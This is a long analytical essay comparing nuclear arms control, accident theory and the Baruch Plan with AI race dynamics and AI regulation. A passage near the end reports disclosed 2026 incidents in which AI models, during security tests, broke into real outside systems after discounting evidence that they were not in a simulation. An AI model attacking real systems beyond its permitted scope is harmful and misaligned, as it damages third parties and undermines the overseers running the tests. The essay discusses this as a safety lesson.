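The chief difficulty is fairness towards China. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join. If China stays out, its leaders would see the group as rivals limiting its access to an important technology, much as Soviet leaders saw the 1946 plan. A ban also gives China more reason to keep trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the group loses its main means of enforcement. Hatz notes a related complaint that an arrangement run by technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between them and everyone else, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

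Verification is the other difficulty. O'Keefe writes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop and that nobody yet knows whether states could check an AI agreement without unacceptable drawbacks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why the drawbacks may be serious. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. This would address one of the conditions that Jervis thought made the security dilemma worst.

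### How close the rivals are

The two-state example treats the rivals as equals, but in practice one is usually ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study how this affects the risks that states take. In the model, each state can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, and an accident would harm both.

They find that the trailing state holds off if the two states are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. If the two are very hostile and the trailing state is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead. In that case, the shared danger falls if it catches up.

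This is also the model in which spending on safety can increase danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state can deploy a cautious system with a 2 per cent risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent risk, and both choose the cautious one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system to 10 per cent. If both states find that acceptable, they switch, and each runs five times its earlier risk. A government that shares safety techniques with a rival would therefore want to know whether the rival will use them to be safer or to deploy a more powerful system.

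In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that rivals compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover that they are close. This complicates the case for verification. Inspections that confirm a rival is keeping a promise reduce fear, but they may make the race more reckless if they also reveal that the rival is only slightly behind.

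The two models have different implications for hostile rivals who are nearly even. One suggests that danger falls when the laggard catches up, and the other that discovering a close race is dangerous. Both treat states as the actors, so the lesson also depends on the modeller's assumptions about what states know and what they can win.

A third model, in Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), describes a deal that the lagging state might accept because it offers more than a permanent second place. That state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides keep the deal because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. The exchange is close to the one in the NPT.

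### The American-Chinese talks of autumn 2026

Recent talks between the United States and China give some idea of how much the actions of states can explain. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

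Trump and Xi made less progress on issues that would affect which country leads in AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them holding hands and briefly hugging, but also reports unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American restrictions on chips to test the improved relations.

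Waltz's theory explains this division quite well. Neither state gains much by misusing an incident channel, and both would suffer if an accident looked like an attack. Each also has its own reasons to keep its commanders in charge of its weapons. These agreements can therefore survive with little verification. Chips, however, affect the two countries' relative power, so a concession by one is a loss the other might exploit. By Aumann's argument, we can infer little from the warmth in Shenzhen, since leaders who planned to race would have been just as friendly.

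The Cold War followed a similar order. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Neither condition has an obvious equivalent in AI yet, so someone who reasons from mechanisms would be less likely than someone who reasons from outcomes to expect limits on AI to follow the incident channel within a decade.

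Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had taken opposite positions on international rules. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control, so its lead in chips does not by itself explain why it would resist limits now. The two countries' relative strength may explain why each wants terms that favour it, but not why one leader offers a plan and another refuses to discuss one.

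### What explanations by states hold fixed

These arguments assume that each state knows its own capabilities. In the two-state game, both governments know what racing would achieve and whether they are doing it. This assumption seems natural for nuclear weapons because a bomb test is hard to miss. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet test, although some senior American officials still doubted the result. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, and that people may recognise it only gradually. The government of the country where it was built might also be slow to recognise it, particularly if a private company had built it.

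Modellers can relax this assumption and still treat states as the actors. Emery-Xu and colleagues include races in which capabilities are unknown, but they don't explain why they are unknown. To explain that, a researcher would have to look at who inside the country had the information and whom they told.

The arguments also assume that a state carries out its decisions. They assume that its laboratories will stop if the government chooses restraint, and that its intelligence services will leave a rival's data centres alone if the government decides against sabotage. O'Keefe comes close to questioning this when he warns that governments may be lenient with their leading companies, but he still treats leniency as the government's choice. The payoff table has no row for a state whose president has agreed to restraint while one of its agencies or companies continues to race.

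## Nuclear history explained by the workings of organisations

During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at an air force base in Montana broke the safety rules by rigging their missiles so that they could launch them without orders from above. When investigators arrived after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out. Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Waltz that first appeared in 1995, uses the incident to show what explanations at the level of states leave out. President Kennedy was trying to keep tight control of American forces, but some of his officers were undermining that control.

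### Why treat organisations as actors

Governments act through organisations, and Sagan gives two reasons why those organisations may not do what leaders want. People in a large organisation can't think through every situation from scratch, so they follow routines and tend to notice only the problems those routines cover. They also disagree about goals. One commander may care most about safety, while another wants a bigger unit or a promotion.

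In 1962 Soviet leaders badly wanted to keep their missiles in Cuba secret. But construction crews laid out the air-defence sites in the same star-shaped pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognised it in photographs.

Waltz's theory explains why the United States wanted nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, but not why its armed services resisted building them. Navy leaders feared that missile submarines would take money from traditional ships. As late as 1956, General Curtis LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile only sixth among the air force's weapons, below four new aircraft. Civilians had to push for both programmes. Sagan points out that Waltz himself thought the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence required, and that he looked for the reason inside the two countries.

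The same reasoning applies to laboratories, regulators and power plant operators. It is most useful for explaining accidents, because governments do not intend them.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a fault stopped the pumps that supplied water to one reactor's steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also inferred from other instruments that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.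 Very little radiation reached the public.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in the long run. *Interactive complexity* means the parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily follow. *Tight coupling* means each step follows quickly from the last, in a fixed order and with little slack. When a system has both, a failure can spread before operators understand it. A university is complex too, but it is loosely coupled, so someone can usually correct a mistake in one department before it affects others.

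Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen often. According to his theory, better operators would not have solved the problem at Three Mile Island. Extra safety devices might not have solved it either, because each one adds parts that can interact.

### The high-reliability school

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that had worked safely for long periods, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and asked what they did right. The post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that such research emphasises, including backup systems, constant training, learning from near-misses, and a culture that puts safety first. People close to a danger also have the authority to act on it without waiting for orders.

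Sagan doubts that these measures work as intended. A leader can escape responsibility for an accident by blaming an operator, and firing the operator is usually cheaper than changing the procedure. Operators know this, so they have a reason not to report near-misses, and the organisation can't learn from the ones that go unreported. A strong culture can make people careful, but it can also lead them to dismiss critics and protect the organisation's reputation.

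*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both schools from an engineering standpoint. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which ranks low on his scale of complexity, has always been dangerous. High-reliability researchers cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that good organisation had made safe. Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

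If they are right, a technology's risk of accidents is not fixed, because its designers can often leave more slack, though this usually makes it less efficient.

### Why backups fail together

Both schools discuss redundancy, the use of several safeguards so that one works if another fails. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in every 100 times that someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

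0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also fails by itself with probability 0.009. The chance of losing both is then about

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or once in 925.

Joint failure is about eleven times as likely as before, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as it was.

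A third safeguard hardly helps if the same cause can also disable it. The chance of losing all three is about 0.001 + 0.009³, or 1 in 1,000. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would help more, reducing the risk to about 1 in 1,700 with only two safeguards.

The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint of its booster rockets. When it launched on a cold morning in 1986, the main seal failed and caused the backup to fail too. Leveson and colleagues add that the backup had made managers more willing to launch in the cold.

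Sagan found a stranger case at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether communications had failed or an attack had begun, so they installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, wanted its own check and kept a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons circling above the base. If the bomber had crashed into the station and its weapons had exploded, the radar would have gone silent and the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, just as in a Soviet attack.

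According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had considered this. In January 1968 a B-52 on the Thule mission did crash, on sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion.

### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's pessimism, because if good organisation can make a dangerous technology safe, it should have done so here. SAC had plenty of money and strict discipline, civilians supervised it, and everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident.

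The two theories lead to different expectations about how people behave, as well as about accidents:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | They catch failures | They sometimes hide or cause failures |
| Near-accidents | Staff report them and commanders correct the procedure | Staff conceal them and commanders blame individuals |
| Strong discipline | It makes people careful | It can also make people protect the organisation |

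Sagan found many near-accidents, several of them during the Cuban crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the resulting alarm rang as the signal that war had begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles and then launched the tenth on a scheduled test, apparently without considering how this might look to Moscow. On 28 October, officers received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. No explosion followed, and they then learned that a radar operator had inserted a test tape.

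Commanders did not change the relevant procedures afterwards, often because nobody had reported the problem to them. They repeated some of the risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

The absence of any accidental nuclear detonation is only weak evidence for the high-reliability school, because such an event is rare. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, it would be about 92 per cent. A tenfold reduction in the yearly risk therefore makes such a record only about twice as likely. This is why Sagan looked at how the near-accidents happened and what people did about them.

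### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

The North American air defence command, NORAD, has a headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where it watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack to test the computers had somehow fed into the live warning display. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

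The staff on duty could not tell at first that the attack was a simulation, and they started the procedures for a real one. A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

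Meanwhile, officers at the Pentagon and SAC checked the warning against sensor data. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter in a memo, which survives with its White House cover note, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, officials noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

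Other accounts are more alarming. According to a summary of the records by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", with 1,400 missiles on its screens. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had increased their alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was trying to reassure the president, so his memo is not a neutral source. Accounts also differ on when Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m. by news of an attack. Some place it on this night, but Kimball places it in June 1980.

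The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and adds that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". But Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

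Brown concluded that the system had worked, because people had checked the warning and caught the mistake. Sagan thinks this conclusion was too comforting. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles then, or the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have believed the screens for longer and launched the bombers.

Brown was right that redundancy helped. The satellites and radars did not depend on the software that had failed, so they were nearly as independent as the safeguards in the first calculation above. But an independent sensor helps only if it detects no launch at the time, and a real Soviet test launch would have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

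The evidence on learning is mixed. NORAD built a separate site for testing software. But in June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in NORAD's warning messages, which reported first 2 and then 200 missiles. SAC's bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, while NORAD was running tests to find the fault, the chip caused another false alarm. This time NORAD kept its fighters on the ground, so its staff had learned something from the false alarm of November 1979.

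GAO, Congress's auditor, had been criticising the computer system since 1978. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) judged the November and June failures preventable and attributed them to errors in procedure and software design. It also found that eight contractors and four air force offices had shared responsibility for developing the system, and that only one of those offices was at NORAD. GAO testified four years later that the system's problems still had some similarity to the earlier ones, even after repairs costing more than $16 million.

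### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

If the richest and most disciplined nuclear organisation had such accidents, poorer countries might have worse ones. Waltz disagreed, arguing that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to look after their weapons because a government that lets a warhead go off by accident risks retaliation. He saw no reason why they should do less well than the United States and the Soviet Union, which had kept control of their arsenals when the weapons were crude and relations between the two countries were at their worst.

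Sagan gave five reasons:

- Poor states can afford fewer safety devices. Inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design in 1991 thought that even a rifle bullet might set it off.
- Many states develop the bomb in secret. Outsiders then have no chance to criticise their safety measures, and engineers can't run full tests of safer designs.
- New nuclear rivals often share a border, so they have only minutes to check a warning. Washington and Moscow had hours in the age of bombers.
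- A leader who fears a sudden attack on the capital may let junior commanders fire without orders. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological missiles during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis.
- Political unrest encourages risks. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China, partly to protect the weapons programme from radicals.

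Waltz could answer some of these points, because a state with ten warheads has far fewer to lose track of than one with ten thousand. Sagan agreed that small arsenals with warheads stored apart from missiles are safer, and wanted Washington and Moscow to move in that direction.

They disagreed more deeply about what incentives can explain. Sagan accepted Waltz's comparison of states to companies in a market, but pointed out that a careless nuclear state might fail by using its weapons, which would be a disaster for everyone else too.

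In March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and the incident gives some support to both Waltz and Sagan. As Waltz would have expected, Pakistan did not retaliate. India first blamed a technical malfunction, and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Sagan would have expected the accident, and probably the dismissals.

### Chemical weapons and plutonium

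To judge whether organisations matter more than states, it is more revealing to compare two organisations that served the same government than to study near-accidents. Each near-accident involves both the state's aims and its organisations' habits, and their effects are hard to separate. Cameron Tracy, a materials scientist who studies arms control, compared two American efforts to get rid of Cold War stockpiles. Both required difficult, large-scale engineering, and the projected cost of each rose to about $40 billion. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, but Tracy found that it had eliminated none of its weapons plutonium.

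In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, mostly by turning it into reactor fuel and irradiating it. The US Department of Energy had little experience with plutonium fuel, but it had experience burying nuclear waste and had run an underground repository in New Mexico since 1999. The department asked Congress for too little money for the fuel programme, then commissioned reports that cited the lack of money as a reason to bury the plutonium instead. It adopted burial in 2016. Russia, which had long objected that someone could dig the plutonium up again, suspended the agreement that year.

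The Army had its own habits, and had dumped chemical weapons in the Atlantic until 1970. But by the time it began destroying them systematically in the 1990s, many of the people who had used the old methods had left. Congress had also reorganised the Defense Department in 1986, and the destruction programme brought the department money. The Army learned to burn the chemicals, and later to neutralise them with other chemicals where local people objected to burning.

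Tracy concludes that the organisations' habits were decisive, but states' interests could also explain some of the evidence. By the 1990s American commanders no longer thought they needed chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks, while plutonium regained its value as rivalry with Russia and China returned. These changes could explain why Washington let the plutonium programme drift. They explain less well why the government had first spent billions on it, or why the department replaced an unfamiliar method with one it already knew.

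### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Comparing incidents at different times within the United States also holds the country constant. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the mistake could be far more serious at full power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

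In December 1979 the American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and circulate such warnings. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies. INPO doesn't publish its ratings, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. In a 1994 book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all.

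In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by 2000 they produced nearly 90 per cent. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year to fewer than one.

INPO deserves only part of the credit. The government regulator also imposed many new requirements after the accident, and in the 1990s more experienced companies took over some of the weaker plants. The system also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid to a thin inner lining. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection. Still, INPO addressed the failure of 1977, when people who knew about a danger had no reliable way to tell those who faced it.

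### What AI researchers take from this level

Researchers who write about AI regulation mostly borrow from the more hopeful side of this literature. Hatz describes several who want AI companies to develop a safety culture, in which staff at every level treat preventing harm as part of their job. She also reports that Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, and the regulator does not have to prove that a system is dangerous. Ortega recommends that companies decide beforehand which events they must report. This would help with the problem Sagan describes, because after a near-miss the people responsible have a reason to decide that it does not count.

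Hatz finds this group of works quite optimistic. They acknowledge that AI is harder to inspect than a reactor, and some suggest that private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body tests its most dangerous models. But reporting rules don't remove people's reasons for staying silent about mistakes. A company that wants to hear about mistakes may also have to protect the people who admit them, as American aviation has done since the 1970s by waiving many penalties for pilots who promptly report their own.

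Four incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show where these lessons might apply. In each, its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The 1979 incident, in which a simulation entered a live system, was also a failure to keep the two separate.

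The tests also resemble the calculation about shared causes. One safeguard was the barrier around the test, and another was the model's own reluctance to attack real targets. The mistaken belief that the barrier was secure weakened both, because it was also why the models were told that nothing was real. This does not fully excuse the models, because Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

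Outside assessors have also begun working inside AI companies. In October Anthropic said it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. The assessors can publish their findings, but the companies can remove some confidential information.

INPO is a useful comparison because its inspectors also worked closely with the companies they judged. Its record suggests asking whether staff tell the AI assessors about near-misses and whether a bad report has consequences for the company. INPO could count on pressure from insurers and from rival companies that feared for their own plants, but it is not yet clear who will put similar pressure on an AI company.

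### Explaining any accident afterwards

Critics object that an organisational theory can explain whatever happens. After an accident, an investigator can always find a confusing control panel or an ignored memo. If there is no accident, a pessimist can say the organisation was lucky. Leveson and colleagues note that readers could take Sagan's collection of near-misses as evidence of luck or of a robust system. Perrow saw a similar problem in his own work, admitting in a footnote that he might have judged how complex some systems were partly from how many accidents they had.

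Sagan responded by comparing the rival theories' predictions about things other than accidents, and by choosing a case that should have favoured the optimists. If staff had reported the tampering in Montana and commanders had changed the rules, that would have counted against his argument. NORAD's separate test site does count against it to some extent, because it is the kind of correction that high-reliability researchers expect.

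This answers the objection that no evidence could count against the theory, but it does not make the theory precise. Sagan can't say how many cover-ups would prove Perrow right, and the archives probably contain more about the alarms that went wrong than about the many days when procedures worked. Leveson and colleagues suggest a stricter test that classifies systems by their design instead of by industry. A researcher could do this for AI companies now by recording how well each separates its tests from live systems, then wait to see which have accidents.

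## What a single case can establish: the Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, has no close equivalent, so researchers cannot compare it with similar cases as they can with reactors or AI companies. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the plan for lessons about technologies such as AI, suggests that the next best parallel is a set of proposals for the international control of aviation, made between 1920 and 1945. Researchers who want to learn a mechanism from the plan's failure therefore have to find it in the records of a single negotiation.

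### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, to study international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still operate power reactors, using fuel from the authority.

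The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no one state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last. The consultants did not specify when the country would stop making bombs, and they deliberately said nothing about penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch to present an American plan, and let him shape it. Baruch kept the authority but changed the terms:

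- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
- Private companies, not the authority, would mine and refine uranium.

Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The United States would guarantee the elimination of its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Since only the United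 States had bombs, it would have had to disarm before anyone could be confident that other countries were not building them.

At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote was not decisive, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet delegation said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. The history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although debate continued into 1948.

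### Four explanations and four lessons

People have drawn different lessons from this failure. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented it as instructive for the next round of missile talks with Moscow. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. A blog post, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, though its author is unsure which lessons matter most.

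To choose among such lessons, we need to know why the plan failed. Historians' work supports at least four explanations, and each would lead someone negotiating an AI agreement to act differently.

| Why the plan failed | What we should find if this is right | Lesson for an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Its terms preserved the American lead | Soviet officials objected, in private as well as in public, to revealing their secrets while the United States kept its bombs | Do not ask the country that is behind to make the first concessions |
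| Stalin had already decided to build a bomb | The Soviet programme began before the plan and continued during the talks | Make the offer before a rival commits itself to racing |
| Secrecy misled American leaders and weakened trust | People with better information could not correct those who set the terms | Let independent experts tell leaders how close their rivals are |
| American politics produced a harsher plan and a poor negotiator | Truman chose Baruch for domestic reasons, and Moscow would have been more open to the earlier version | Keep the negotiation apart from domestic fights over AI |

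### How process tracing works

In process tracing, a researcher works out what evidence should exist if each explanation is correct, then looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful kinds of test.

A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If Stalin's decision to build a bomb doomed the plan, he must have made it before the talks failed. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so the explanation passes. It would have failed if the programme had begun in 1948. But passing the test proves little, because a leader willing to bargain might also have started a programme as insurance.

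A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that hardly any other explanation would produce. An order from early 1946 telling Soviet diplomats to refuse all terms would be such evidence. Failing to find one would prove little, since Stalin may have given such an order without writing it down.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a historian thinks there is an even chance that Stalin had ruled out every possible deal. The historian judges that a crash programme was 95 per cent likely if he had, and 60 per cent likely if he had not. Finding the programme raises the probability that he had ruled out a deal to

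0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 per cent.

Finding no programme would have cut it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of finding an order to refuse all terms if Stalin had ruled out a deal, and a 2 per cent chance if he had not. Finding the order would raise the probability that he had ruled out a deal from 50 to 94 per cent, while failing to find it would lower that probability only to 42 per cent.

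### What historians have found

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. None of the cables he describes is conclusive. In November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. Stalin approved a new clause calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies.

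A leader who wanted a deal could have approved this apparent concession, but so could one who only wanted to look reasonable. A month earlier, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The new inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had its veto. Holloway doubts that Stalin and Molotov thought agreement was possible or even desirable.

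Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his own weapons. If that was part of Stalin's reason, his decision depended partly on the American lead, and the first two explanations in the table partly describe the same cause. A fairer offer might have changed what Stalin expected of Truman, or Stalin might have dismissed it as a trick.

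There is good evidence that the terms were lopsided. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process, but a propagandist would have written the same thing whatever Stalin's real reasons were. A similar criticism from Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, is stronger evidence. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Even if the terms were unfair, the Soviet Union may have refused them for other reasons.

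The evidence on secrecy is strongest for the American side. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. In September 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Secrecy rules stifled this disagreement, and Groves could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the information he had. Truman accepted Groves's view. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a weaker one because they thought the United States would stay dominant for decades. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

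Secrecy also kept the American armed forces from learning how few bombs they had. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

This explains why American negotiators felt little need to compromise, but not why Stalin refused. Fears about atomic secrets weakened support for cooperation in the United States, especially after news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy.

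American politics clearly shaped the plan. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch said he would not be a mere "messenger boy" for the earlier report, and appointed friends who knew little about atomic energy as advisers. He concentrated on the veto. Acheson and others pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the rest could go to war whether or not it vetoed a resolution. But by then Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly back down.

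It is much less clear that another negotiator would have succeeded. The Acheson–Lilienthal report also had the United States give up its bombs last, and Stalin opposed foreign inspection on Soviet territory. Frederick Osborn later replaced Baruch, and the deadlock continued. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking Osborn to withdraw the United States from the talks. But relations between the two countries had also worsened, so the continued deadlock is only weak evidence that Baruch made little difference.

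### When several causes are each enough

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Besides the causes in the table, they stress that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where the Soviet facilities were, and so which targets to bomb. No choice of negotiator could have removed this problem. They think better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan either. Success would have required a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong.

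Overdetermination makes it hard to identify causes by asking what would have happened without them. Suppose that each of three obstacles had an 80 per cent chance of sinking the plan, independently of the others. The chance of failure is then

1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent.

Removing one obstacle, such as the unfair terms, lowers the chance of failure only to 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. If unfair terms were the only obstacle to an AI agreement, however, removing them would cut it from 80 per cent to zero. A cause that barely affected the outcome in 1946 could therefore be decisive elsewhere, and a historian who looks only at the outcome would miss it.

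No one can repeat 1946 with a different plan, either. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that history offers no direct counterfactuals, as Hatz reports, and that complex processes rarely unfold the same way twice. Claims about how Stalin would have responded to a better offer rest partly on the documents and partly on general beliefs about Stalin and about states.

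### One case and a one-sided record

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they have, in effect, a sample of one. A single large shock might have changed the outcome, so they advise against using that outcome as the main evidence. They recommend studying instead the many moments within the episode when people received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy.

This advice is sensible and gives a researcher far more than one observation, but the observations are not independent. Groves influenced Truman's estimate of the American monopoly, the public's estimate and the information that reached war planners, so three apparent examples of secrecy leading to bad decisions may all result from the influence of one unusually powerful general.

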